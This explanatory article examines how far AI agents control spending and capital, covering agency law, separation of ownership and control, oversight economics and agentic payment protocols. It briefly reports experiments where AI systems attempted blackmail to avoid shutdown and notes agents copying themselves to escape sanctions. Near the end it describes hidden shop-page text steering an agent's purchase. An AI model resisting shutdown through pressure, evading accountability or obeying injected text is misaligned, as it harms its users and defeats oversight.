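# Tracking autonomous economic agency and capital controlled by AI systems

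## What it means for an AI system to act as an economic principal

Software has made economic choices on people's behalf for decades. Programs reorder stock, adjust air fares, place advertisements and trade shares, usually within limits a company has set in advance. More recently, businesses and households have begun to use AI agents, which are software systems, usually built on a language model, that pursue a goal by choosing and taking their own steps. An AI agent can compare suppliers, ask for quotations, place an order and pay for it. People who track this activity want to know how much money it involves and how much of each decision humans still make.

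An economic principal is a party that transacts on its own account and its own judgment, rather than on another's instructions. A shopkeeper who buys stock for her own shop does both. If she delegates the buying, someone else may exercise the judgment while the account remains hers. Under current law, an AI system cannot own money or be a party to a contract, so the account always belongs to a person or company, but that owner can gradually hand over the judgment to software.

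### From fixed rules to AI agents

A firm that sells printer paper might restock by a fixed rule. The manager writes an instruction to order 500 boxes from the usual supplier at the contract price when fewer than 200 remain. The program checks the count and sends the order. The manager has specified the supplier, quantity, price and trigger, and the same stock count always produces the same order.

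A learning algorithm replaces some of those lines with estimates from data. The firm supplies several years of sales records and an objective, such as minimizing the combined cost of storage and lost sales. Before the school year, the program might forecast sales of 60 boxes a day. If delivery takes five days, the firm will sell 300 boxes while it waits, so with a safety margin of 40, the program reorders once stock falls to 340. In a quiet month, the forecast drops to 20 a day and the reorder level falls too. Managers still choose the supplier, the goods and the objective, but the program calculates the forecast and the reorder level.

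The manager can give a language-model agent an instruction in ordinary words, such as "keep the shop supplied with paper for less than €4,000 a month". The agent may read the stock records, find that the usual supplier has raised its price, ask two others for quotations, accept one and pay. It may switch to a cheaper recycled grade. Nobody listed these steps for the agent, but the manager still sets the goal and the budget, and can review what happened and change the instruction.

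The same gradient appears in legal rules for automated trade. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, UNCITRAL (2025), published a guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that states can enact. The guide distinguishes deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, from non-deterministic ones, whose output in a particular case can be predicted only as a range of probabilities. It also distinguishes AI systems, which perform actions to reach predefined objectives, from simpler systems, which perform only predefined actions. The two distinctions do not always coincide, since a trained forecasting model can be fully deterministic and still produce an order that no person chose. Unpredictability makes a system harder to audit, but prescribing goals instead of actions leaves the manager with less to decide.

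### Principals, agents and tools

In law, "principal" and "agent" both refer to persons. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a digest of US common law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship in which one person, the principal, and another, the agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. As a fiduciary, the agent owes the principal loyalty and must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. The agent may not take a side payment from a third party and must stay within the authority granted. A purchasing manager who signs for 500 boxes within her authority commits the firm to pay for them.

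An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because a program cannot consent and owes nobody a duty. *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025) makes the general point that the legal definition need not cover everything that people in commerce call an agent.

Economists use "principal" and "agent" more loosely. To them, a principal is anyone who engages another to perform a service and delegates some authority to make decisions. They are mainly interested in whether the delegate's aims differ from the principal's and how much the principal can observe. Their definition doesn't require consent or fiduciary duty. The stock-ordering agent fits it well enough, if a machine can be a delegate.

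Because the program is not a legal agent, contract law needs another way to decide who must pay for what it orders. UNCITRAL's approach is to attribute the program's actions to a person. Its guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. Under article 7 of the Model Law, the parties may agree in advance whose act an automated order is. Without such an agreement, the order counts as the act of the person who used the system for that purpose. In a dispute, the relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited. A surprising result does not by itself prevent attribution, and the user need not have known about the individual operations.

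An optional exception covers extreme cases. Suppose the paper firm's agent orders 50,000 boxes instead of 500. The supplier cannot rely on the order if the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew or should have known that the firm did not expect it.

English law starts from a similar premise. According to the law firm Freshfields's summary, a July 2026 statement on AI harms by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, assumes that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable, so responsibility has to fall on someone else.

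These rules determine who is legally responsible for a purchase, but not who or what chose it. A rule that binds a firm to orders nobody in the firm knew about makes sense only if someone or something outside its staff can make the choice. UNCITRAL was wary of describing machines as choosing. It avoided the words "decision" and "autonomous" in case readers inferred that a machine has a will, and it treated an output as the result of a process that the real decision maker had deployed.

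For tracking control, a system decides a transaction when its output determines which transaction takes place and no person has already made that choice. This definition is less demanding than one a statute might sensibly use, and it does not require the system to have a will. An agent that picks the supplier meets it, whereas a fixed reorder rule does not, because the manager chose the order when she wrote the rule.

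### Five questions about control

Formal ownership of an asset is legal title to it and the rights that go with that title. Effective control is the power to decide in practice what happens to the asset. Control can move to someone or something else while ownership stays the same. Five questions help to locate control in a given case: who sets the objective, who selects each transaction, who approves it, who can stop or reverse it, and who receives the proceeds. These questions are a working device and do not come from law or official statistics.

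The table lists the answers to these questions for three arrangements: a standing order that pays the rent each month, a fund that holds the shares in a published index, and an AI agent that shops within a budget. The shopping agent works under a mandate, which is authority a person gives in advance, with limits such as amount, purpose and expiry.

| | Standing bank order | Index fund | Shopping agent with a budget |
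|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the objective | The account holder | The fund company, by adopting an index; the investor, by choosing the fund | The user |
| Selects each transaction | The account holder, once for the whole series | Mostly the index rules, which the index's publisher writes | The AI agent |
| Approves it | The account holder, at the start only | Nobody judges each share on its merits; fund staff supervise the trading | Nobody, inside the mandate |
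| Can stop or reverse it | The account holder can cancel future payments; recovering a past one is harder | The investor can sell; the fund company can change the index | The user can withdraw the mandate; undoing a purchase depends on the seller and the law |
| Receives the proceeds | The landlord gets the rent, the account holder the home | Investors, less fees | The user gets the goods, the seller the price |

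In all three cases, the person whose money is at stake does not approve the transaction when it happens. A count of "payments without human approval" would therefore include both last month's rent and the AI shopper's purchase. They differ in who selected the payee, the amount and the date. The account holder chose these for the rent, while the AI shopper chose them for its purchase, within a purpose and a spending limit set by its user.

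Index funds are difficult to classify for a different reason. The investor does not pick the shares, but the fund can operate without AI by following rules that people wrote and can change. The amount of money managed by rules is therefore weak evidence of how much AI systems control.

The objective is also harder to assign than the table suggests. Users often rely on systems that other companies built and operate, and UNCITRAL's guide acknowledges that the parties to a contract may have limited control over how such a system works. If a shopping agent favours certain sellers because of how its provider designed it, the provider has set part of the objective without appearing in the mandate. *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for the "shadow principals" of AI agents, and that lawyers should rework those tools rather than abandon them.

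Proceeds go to people or companies in every column. An AI system that was a full economic principal would keep what it earned and spend it on goals that no person had set. None of the three arrangements comes close to that, although the shopping agent has taken over selection and the mandate has removed the approval step.

Payments show how far those two rows can shift. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, took up the subject in September 2026. Its *Agentic Payments* (2026) defines agentic payments, in the narrow sense, as payment processes that AI agents plan, start and steer towards a goal on their own, within rules and authorisations set in advance. Their autonomy varies widely. At the low end, the user gives an explicit order and fixes the amount and the means of payment, and the agent only carries out the technical step of triggering the payment, much like a banking app with a conversational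 interface.

At the high end of autonomy, the agent chooses the means of payment, the timing and the settlement route, and starts payments within its mandate without asking the user again. In the most extreme case, it can act on signals from other applications without the user's explicit involvement. The Bundesbank expects preset limits, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted means of payment, to restrict the agent in practice, and compares them to a direct debit mandate.

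The comparison between a direct debit and a highly autonomous agent works well for the form of the authority but less well for who uses it. A direct debit lets a known creditor collect what is due, whereas the agent is the payer's own software and may choose the creditor.

The term "agentic payment" is most useful when limited to a payment that an AI agent decides on and starts within a mandate, without a person approving that particular payment. In agentic commerce, an agent searches, compares, selects or orders, whether or not it also pays. A customer who lets an agent find a pair of shoes and then presses the payment button herself has engaged in agentic commerce but made an ordinary payment. The Bundesbank notes that people sometimes equate the two because the customer may not see the payment step. It also reports that agentic payments still have a small market share and are mostly at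 an early stage of development.

### What there is to measure

Interest in these figures comes partly from a worry that people could lose influence over the economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies serve human interests in part because they depend on human work and human choices, and that people could lose influence as AI replaces both. According to the paper, this could happen during a boom, when people are growing richer in absolute terms but directing a shrinking part of the economy. Growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, would not reveal the change.

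In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues proposed measures that might track AI's role in the economy. These were the AI share of GDP (as a category distinct from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. They also suggested watching how wealth divides between industries that rely heavily on AI and industries centred on people. They did not compute any of these measures. They cited conventional US figures, with consumer spending at around 70% of GDP and pay for labour at around 60%, to show that people still dominate both demand and supply.

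The proposed measures track different things. An AI share of GDP measures production, but a system can produce a large amount under close human direction, as a factory robot does, or produce very little while directing a lot of spending.

Unsupervised spending and corporate decisions made by AI are closer measures of control, but each needs a definition before anyone can count it. If "unsupervised" means only that nobody approved the individual payment, it includes an AI agent sending the rent on a date and in an amount its user fixed. Requiring that software also selected the transaction gives a smaller and more informative number. Counting major corporate decisions made primarily by AI requires deciding which decisions are major, and what "primarily" means when an AI system drafts five options and a board picks one. Kulveit and colleagues leave open a related research question about how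 to distinguish AI that extends human capabilities from AI that displaces human influence.

Most of the monetary figures now cited measure other things, and some are flows while others are stocks, so they cannot all be added together. A flow is an amount per period, such as a household's yearly spending, and a stock is an amount at one moment, such as its bank balance. Payments and trading volume are flows, while assets under management, the total a fund manager looks after for clients, are a stock.

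Adding the capital a program manages to its trading volume gives a meaningless total, because volume depends on the length of the period and capital does not. Suppose a program manages a fund of $100 million and trades $10 million of shares a day. Over a year of 250 trading days, its volume is $2.5 billion, which is 25 times the size of the fund because the program trades the same capital repeatedly. The sum would be $2.6 billion for the year but about $308 million for a month.

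Adding up payments or trading volume does not give a meaningful total either, although both are flows. If the paper firm pays a wholesaler €1,000 and the wholesaler pays the mill €700, €1,700 has changed hands for paper worth €1,000. GDP avoids this duplication by counting only the value that each business adds. A share trade contributes almost nothing to GDP beyond the broker's fee, because it only transfers an existing asset. AI's share should therefore be measured against a total of the same kind, with agentic payments compared to all payments in the same market and period, or assets that software manages compared to all managed assets on the same date.

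## How control separates from ownership

Formal ownership and effective control separated in large companies long before software could make purchases. *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means, argued that shareholders owned the biggest US companies but no longer controlled them. Economists have debated ever since how common this is, whether it harms owners and what keeps managers in check. The same questions arise when a program makes the decisions.

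### Berle and Means

*The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931) presented much of the evidence a year before the book. It distinguished ownership (having an interest in an enterprise) from control (having power over it) and management (acting on its behalf). For example, a child may own a business that a guardian controls and a hired manager runs day to day.

According to Means, whoever has the actual power to select all or most of a company's board of directors controls the company. He described five types of control and classified the 200 largest US non-financial corporations by type as of the end of 1929.

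| Type of control | How it works | Share of companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost complete ownership | A small group holds about 80% of the stock or more | 6% | 4% |
| Majority control | A small group holds more than half | 5% | 2% |
| Legal device | Pyramids of companies, non-voting shares or voting trusts give control to a small investment | 21% | 22% |
| Minority control | A holding of roughly 20% or more attracts enough other votes to win elections | 23% | 14% |
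| Management control | No shareholder is large enough to dominate, so managers in effect choose the directors | 44% | 58% |

The remaining 1% of companies were in the hands of receivers.

A pyramid is a chain of companies in which each owns a controlling stake in the next. Someone who owns just over half of one company, which owns just over half of another, controls the second company with little more than a quarter of the investment in it. With less than $20 million, the Van Sweringen brothers used this method to control eight railroads with combined assets of over $2 billion.

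Managers can control a company without such a device. The largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad held 0.34% of its stock, and the twenty largest together held 2.7%. Small shareholders could ignore the annual election or sign a proxy form giving their votes to a committee that the existing managers had picked. The managers could therefore virtually appoint their own successors.

The percentages depend on some rough judgments. Means put the line between minority and management control at about 20% of the stock. He usually treated holdings between 5% and 20% as joint control and split the company between the two categories. He also traced control upwards, so a railroad under the minority control of a second railroad counted as management-controlled if managers ran the second. He had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies. He relied on newspaper reports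 and "street knowledge" for some of the others, and he described many of his results as careful guesses.

The pattern is also less general than the US figures suggest. In *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1999), La Porta, López-de-Silanes and Shleifer found that relatively few large companies in 27 wealthy economies had dispersed shareholders, except in countries whose laws protected shareholders well. Families or the state usually held control, often through pyramids. After surveying the challenges to Berle and Means, Cheffins and Bank still considered the separation an apt reference point for the United States.

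Under Means's test, a firm that hands its purchasing to an AI agent has changed its management but not who controls it, as long as its owners can replace the agent. This holds even if the agent effectively decides which supplier gets each order. The owners' power to replace it would weaken if nobody else knew how to do the work, or if the owners judged the agent only by its own reports. A family with a controlling stake is better placed to notice this than thousands of small shareholders, who rely on managers to do so.

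### What delegation costs the owner

Owners delegate to save time or gain skills they lack, but they bear a cost when the delegate chooses differently from how they would have chosen. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined agency cost as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on bonding, and the residual loss. Bonding covers guarantees that the agent will not harm the principal or will pay compensation if it does. The residual loss is the value the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the best ones for the principal.

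Suppose a firm lets an AI agent order its printer paper. Each month, staff spend €200 worth of time checking the orders, and the agent's provider spends €50 on insurance against mistaken orders. The insurance takes the place of bonding because the agent has no money of its own. The firm also pays €150 more for paper than it would with ideal purchasing. These add up to an agency cost of €400 a month. If the agent saves €1,000 a month in wages, that is more than the agency cost, so the firm has good reason to keep delegating.

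A firm receives bills for monitoring and insurance but not for the residual loss. To find that loss, it would have to compare its orders with better ones it could have placed. Jensen and Meckling also counted budget limits and operating rules as monitoring, so the spending cap in an AI agent's mandate counts too.

Henry Manne challenged Berle and Means on how large the residual loss can grow in a big company. In *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (1965), he argued that bad management lowers a company's share price. An outsider can then buy the shares cheaply, replace the managers and profit from the recovery. Managers who fear such a takeover have a reason to serve shareholders, even if no shareholder watches them.

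Other critics looked for evidence of harm in company results. Stigler and Friedland (1983), in *The Literature of Economics*, examined figures from around the time of the book and found no clear effect of management control on profits or executive pay. Robert Larner had earlier applied the Berle and Means categories to the 500 largest US non-financial corporations of 1963 and concluded that large companies had departed only slightly from maximizing profit. A critic in a journal's *Book Reviews* called Larner's study highly useful but did not think the evidence supported this conclusion.

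If owners can lose control without a visible effect on their profits, growth in the spending that AI agents direct does not by itself show that owners are worse off. But these studies are only partly reassuring about AI agents. The managers in them may have behaved much as owners wished because they could lose their jobs, bonuses and reputations.

### The four steps of a decision

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked why organizations survive when the people who make the decisions bear little of the financial result. They divided a decision into four steps:

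- initiation, which means generating proposals for using resources and making contracts;
- ratification, which means choosing the proposals that will go ahead;
- implementation, which means carrying them out;
- monitoring, which means measuring how well the decision makers did and rewarding them accordingly.

Fama and Jensen called initiation and implementation, which usually fall to the same people, "decision management". They called ratification and monitoring "decision control". They hypothesized that organizations whose managers do not bear the losses survive by giving decision control to someone else. For instance, a board approves the chief executive's plans, and auditors recommend that an employee who bills customers not also record their payments.

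When the paper firm delegates to software, the steps move at different times.

| Step | A clerk buys | An AI agent drafts orders | An AI agent buys within a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Clerk | AI agent | AI agent |
| Ratification | Manager, for each order | Manager, for each order | Manager, once, by setting the mandate |
| Implementation | Clerk | Clerk | AI agent |
| Monitoring | Manager | Manager | Manager, after the event |

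Control over purchasing can move to AI agents while the owners keep the same shares. An agent that drafts orders takes over initiation, but the manager can still refuse each one. Under a mandate, she approves a whole class of orders before any are drafted. If the firm then sets up another AI agent to review the purchases, most of the monitoring moves to software as well. If the buyer and reviewer are built on the same language model, they might make the same mistakes, and separating the two jobs would then add little protection.

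Fama and Jensen allowed for small firms in which the same few people manage and control decisions. Such firms can work well if those people are also the owners. A shopkeeper needs no board because she bears the losses from her own mistakes. An AI agent with a broad mandate combines management with much of the control but bears none of the losses. Since the agent cannot own shares, the firm has to rely on checks from outside the agent.

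Those checks may be hard to carry out. In a legal analysis of AI agents, Kolt (2026) warns that ordinary monitoring might fail when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, or act in ways that surprise people. An AI agent may also pass parts of a task to other agents. Under common law, a human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if the principal consents or an emergency leaves no time to ask. Kolt asks whether an AI subagent should have to disclose information to the person at the top of the chain or only to the agent that created it. If it reports only to that agent, the person monitoring the purchase sees only that agent's summary of the subagent's report.

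### Formal and real authority

A manager who approves every order may still decide very little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal can keep all the formal authority and still lose most of the real authority, because the agent knows more.

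The principal and the agent face several projects that look the same until someone investigates them. At least one is so bad that neither would pick a project blindly. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. There are three possible outcomes:

- With probability *E*, the principal is informed and picks the project she prefers, whatever the agent proposes.
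- With probability (1 − *E*)*e*, only the agent is informed, and the principal approves the agent's proposal.
- With probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*), neither is informed and nothing goes ahead.

Suppose a person investigates 5% of an AI agent's proposals well enough to judge them, and the agent is informed on 90%. The person's choice decides 5% of cases, the agent's choice decides 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90), and nothing happens in the other 9.5%. The agent therefore makes about 94% of the decisions that go ahead, although the person had the right to refuse every one.

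The principal can sensibly approve without checking, because she expects the agent's favourite project to be worth something to her. Aghion and Tirole write this value as a fraction α of *B*, the value of her own favourite. Her expected gain, before subtracting the cost of investigating, is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*. If *B* is €100 and α is 0.8, she expects €5 from the cases she investigates and €68.40 from those she leaves to the agent, or €73.40 in all.

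If she investigates 10% instead of 5%, the total rises to only €74.80, so the extra checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than €1.40 per proposal. In general, the gain from checking is proportional to 1 − α*e*, so it shrinks as the agent becomes better informed or its aims move closer to the principal's. If the agent were informed on 99% of proposals and α were 0.95, the same extra checking would gain about €0.30 per proposal. An owner therefore has the least reason to check the agents that serve her best, and she may be out of practice if one of them later starts serving her badly.

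The 85.5% figure includes cases in which the person would have made the same choice, so it measures who selected the project, not how often the owner lost by the choice. The figure also depends on the person expecting to gain by approving proposals she has not investigated. If one bad proposal could ruin the firm, she might refuse everything she had not examined, and the agent's real authority would fall sharply.

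The basic version of the model fits software better than one might expect, because its agent receives a fixed wage and does not respond to money. The model's account of effort fits less well. A human subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, so bosses sometimes gain by intervening less. An AI agent's effort depends mainly on its training, instructions and computing budget, so owners have less reason to hold back from checking its work.

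Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency both increase a subordinate's real authority. A boss with many subordinates examines each proposal less closely, and a boss with little time is more likely to approve one without checking it. Both conditions can easily arise when one employee supervises dozens of AI agents that act within seconds.

One proposed measure of real authority is how often superiors overrule their subordinates. The count needs a correction, because subordinates stop proposing what they expect their superiors to reject. If staff approve 99% of an AI agent's proposals, the proposals may be excellent, the agent may have learned what they tend to approve, or the staff may not be reading them. A firm could test whether staff are reading the proposals by planting bad ones and counting how many they catch.

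### Which restraints carry over to AI systems

Dismissal, pay, reputation, liability and takeover restrain human managers. They can remove a bad manager or make someone pay for the damage, and the prospect of this makes other managers more careful. Removal and compensation for damage can also work for AI systems, with some adjustment. It is much more doubtful that the threat of either would deter an AI system, and researchers disagree about this.

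Dismissal carries over most directly to AI agents. A firm that has another way to get the work done can switch off an agent or withdraw its mandate without notice or severance pay. But the threat of dismissal may provoke resistance instead of the compliance an owner wants. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

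Performance pay is poorly suited to controlling AI agents. Bonuses and share options tie a manager's self-interest to the owner's, but Kolt says an AI agent arguably has no self-interest. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey: "robots don't necessarily care about money". Developers could perhaps make an agent care about money, but it would then have a reason to put its own finances ahead of its user's. Kolt also points out that problems with AI agents often come from a lack of competence. A bonus would not help a customer-service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case.

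*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes a more optimistic case for incentives other than money. It treats an AI agent's length of service, retained memory and reputation as terms that a contract can vary. A term counts as an incentive only if it can change the agent's behaviour, and the paper proposes to measure that response instead of assuming it. This is a sensible condition for any claim that a reward or penalty constrains what software does.

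The companies that supply AI agents do respond to financial incentives, sometimes against the customer's interests. A provider that charges by the amount of text its model processes may be tempted to run a cheaper model than the customer expects. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* cites work by Saig and colleagues on contracts that remove this temptation. Kolt observes that for-profit companies build the most advanced agents, and that these agents do not by default show the undivided loyalty the law expects of a human agent.

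Reputation restrains people because their record follows them. Fama and Jensen argued that outside directors guard shareholders' interests partly to protect their own reputations, which suffer if a company's controls fail. An AI agent can escape its record more easily. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed business open a "phoenix company" to escape its debts. Providers and named models can still have reputations, so reputation may influence the people who build agents even if it doesn't restrain the agent that made a particular purchase.

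*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that financial and criminal penalties can be imposed on a human agent but not on a software agent, so liability also falls on people. Whoever is liable for an AI agent's orders therefore has a reason to supervise it. Arbel and colleagues doubt that this will be enough once agents run for long periods with little supervision, because the liable person may not know what the agent is doing.

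Arbel and colleagues would aim some penalties at the AI systems themselves. They argue that a competent system would avoid conduct that made it lose money or computing power, even if it did not care about money for its own sake, because almost any long-term goal takes both. The penalty would have to reach the right system, however, and AI systems can copy themselves, merge and disappear. To solve this, they propose a new kind of company that humans own and AI systems run. Their argument is strongest for a system with stable goals and resources to lose, and has little force for an agent that shuts down after one purchase.

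Compensation is easier to arrange than deterrence. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests that AI agents could be required to carry registered capital or insurance. The idea is modeled on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave managed and that capped the owner's liability for what the slave did. Jensen and Meckling's term for this kind of guarantee is bonding. The capital or insurance would compensate an injured supplier whether or not the loss deterred the agent, and an insurer would have its own reasons to examine how the agent worked.

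A listed company that hands its management to software can still be taken over. If the software performs badly and the share price falls, a bidder can buy the company and replace both the software and the managers who chose it. The threat of takeover is a weaker restraint if rival companies rely on similar software, since a bidder may then have nothing better to install. It also depends on who votes the shares, and index funds now cast many of those votes. A household whose shopping agent wastes its money has no share price to monitor and no bidder to step in, so it has to notice the waste itself and switch to another provider. Over the long run, ownership may protect even shareholders with full legal rights only as far as they can still judge what the software does.

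## How an AI agent makes a payment

An AI agent can pay with its owner's card over existing card networks, or it can send a digital token from a wallet that someone has funded for it. Visa, which studied agent payments with the data firm Artemis, expects cards to suit purchases made for a person, such as a flight, and tokens to suit "micro commerce", the small, frequent payments that one program makes to another. Each method leaves different records, which limit what anyone can count afterwards.

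### Buying shoes by card

Suppose a shopper asks an AI agent to buy running shoes in size 42 by Friday for no more than €120. This instruction, called the mandate, sets the product, a maximum price and an expiry date, and leaves the shop, brand and exact price to the agent. If the price limit appears only in the conversation, the shopper depends on the agent to respect it, but a card network or bank that also has the limit on record can refuse a larger payment.

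If an agent paid with the shopper's card number, anyone who stole the number from it could spend the shopper's money. The card network therefore issues a token, a substitute number that it can restrict to one agent, shop or amount. A thief who copies a token restricted to one shop cannot use it at another. Visa sells this as a service to agent developers and shops. Its Intelligent Commerce Connect, launched in April 2026, combines tokens with spending controls and authentication, according to CX Network's *American Express and Visa put their money on agentic commerce*.

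The agent finds a pair of shoes for €95 and goes to the checkout. Many shops block automated visitors because some bots copy prices or test stolen cards, so the shop needs a way to recognise a legitimate agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent adds a cryptographic signature to its web request, and the shop checks the signature against a registered key. This lets the shop confirm that a known agent sent the request, but not that the shopper wanted these shoes.

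The shop then sends the token and the amount to the card network, which matches the token to the card and asks the issuer, the shopper's bank, to authorise the payment. The issuer checks the available credit and looks for signs of fraud. Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said at a payments conference in September 2026 that at this step the payer's side would have to prove that the agent has authority to pay on the buyer's behalf (Daly, *Fed's Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce*, 2026). He also warned that fraud systems may need recalibrating because they mostly look for human patterns (webindia123, *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales*, 2026). For example, they may flag an agent's purchase as fraud if it buys at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar shop.

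If the shoes never arrive, the shopper can ask her card issuer for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop's bank. She has a weaker case if the agent misread the size chart and ordered the wrong size, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered and she had told the agent to buy shoes.

In the United States, a shopper's grounds for disputing an agent's purchase depend on whether she paid by credit or debit card, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Credit card law covers some disputes about goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which governs debit cards, mainly covers unauthorised transfers and processing errors. The act generally does not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it. An AI agent is not a person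 in law, so a court would have to decide whether this rule applies to the company that runs the agent. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, expects agentic payments to expose further gaps in the act.

### Buying one data request through x402

x402 is an open protocol that makes payment part of a web request. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare developed it, and the Linux Foundation now looks after it. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a reply code that the web's engineers set aside in the 1990s and that websites hardly ever used.

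Suppose an agent is preparing a market report and needs one company's credit record, which a data seller offers for one cent. The purchase follows the sequence that Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, describes:

1. The agent requests the record from the seller's server, much as a browser requests a page.
2. The server replies "402 Payment Required" and states the price, the token it accepts and the address to pay.
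3. The agent repeats the request and attaches a signed authorisation, which permits a transfer of one cent to that address.
4. A facilitator, a service that processes the payment, verifies the signature, submits the transfer to a blockchain and pays the network's fee.
5. One cent moves from the agent's wallet to the seller's, and the server sends the record.

The agent pays in a stablecoin, a digital token whose value is tied to a currency. This is nearly always USDC, which is tied to the dollar. The facilitator cannot raise the price or redirect the payment, because any change would invalidate the signature, but it also cannot check whether the agent's owner wanted the data.

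Nobody reviews the payment between the signature and the transfer. The limits in the agent's software protect the owner, and if those fail, the owner can lose no more than the wallet's balance. The protocol has no equivalent of a chargeback, so an owner who receives a useless record has to ask the seller for a refund.

### Why cards do not suit one-cent payments

Card fees usually include a fixed amount for each transaction. Suppose a payment company charges sellers 30 cents plus 2.9% of the price. The fee is $3.20 on a $100 pair of shoes, but just over 30 cents on a one-cent data request, or thirty times the price. The seller loses money on any sale below about 31 cents, even if the data costs nothing to supply.

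Sellers can avoid this by combining purchases. A thousand separate one-cent charges would cost the seller about $300 in fees, while one bill for $10 would cost 59 cents. Cards can therefore support very low prices if the buyer opens an account and pays in advance or at the end of the month. x402 is more useful when an agent needs one record from a seller it has never dealt with.

Visa reports that newer blockchains have cut the cost of settling a payment to fractions of a cent. With a fee of a tenth of a cent, a one-cent sale would be worth making, even though the fee would be 10% of the price.

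### What each standard records

Several groups of companies are writing standards for payments by AI agents. The standards serve different purposes, and one purchase may use more than one.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed digital records to verify that a user authorised an agent's purchase. The records link the user's instruction to the basket and the payment. In April 2026, Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins.

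OpenAI and the payment company Stripe run the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which connects AI assistants to shops so that users can buy within a conversation. A payment is not agentic if the user confirms the final order.

Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain for payments, launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026, with contributions from Visa. Like x402, it lets programs pay each other for data or computing. It now handles payments in ordinary currencies as well as payments on a blockchain.

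Mastercard Agent Pay registers agents and issues them card tokens. In June 2026, Mastercard announced an extension, Agent Pay for Machines, for very large numbers of very small payments, American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* reported. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has the narrower purpose of helping shops recognise agents. The two networks are also working with the payment company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol, according to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026).

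The table compares the records that the standards are designed to leave.

| Standard | Is the payer marked as an agent? | Is the person behind it identified? | Can anyone see the mandate's limits afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Yes, to the companies handling the payment | Through the user's signature, but not publicly | Yes, if those companies keep the signed mandate |
| ACP | The shop knows that the order came through an assistant | The shop gets the buyer's details for delivery | Only the limits on the payment token, not the full instruction |
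| MPP | No, any program can pay | Not on the blockchain; a card company would know its customer | At most a spending cap |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes, to the shop | It can carry details that help a shop recognise its customer | No |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Yes, to the network and the issuer | The issuer knows the cardholder | The token's limits, but not necessarily the full instruction |
| x402 | No | No, the blockchain shows only a wallet address | No |

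The public record of x402 payments does not show which payers are AI agents, and most records that do are private. Hodge points out that a scheduled script and an AI agent leave the same trace on the blockchain. Owners can list their agents in public registries, but few do, and nobody verifies the listings. The total of all x402 payments therefore overstates what agents spend through x402.

Card figures, by contrast, probably undercount agent payments. A card network can count the payments made with its agent tokens, but when an agent types a saved card number into a checkout page, the payment looks like one made by its owner. Even a complete count of token payments would mix purchases that a person confirmed with purchases the agent chose alone. A statistician would need the mandate as well as the payment to separate them.

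Banks want the same information for settling disputes, because they may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised. In September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, ASB Bank, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published joint principles for agentic commerce, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The banks asked for an auditable record of the customer's instruction, the authority granted, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026).

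Such a record would let researchers measure delegated spending much more accurately, if banks agreed to publish totals. But the principles do not bind the companies that build the agents. Pizzolato (2026) observed in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that payment companies were already going ahead. In a paper on payment priorities, Visa acknowledges that the industry still needs verifiable signatures of intent, structured data about the basket, and liability rules for purchases with no human present.

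### When a payment goes wrong

An agent reads text written by strangers, and some of that text may be designed to redirect its spending. For example, a shop could hide a sentence in a product page telling AI agents that all other shoes in size 42 are out of stock. If an agent relies on this claim and pays €119 for a poor pair, its signature is still genuine, the token works and the price is within the mandate. The security checks establish who sent the payment but cannot detect that someone misled the agent.

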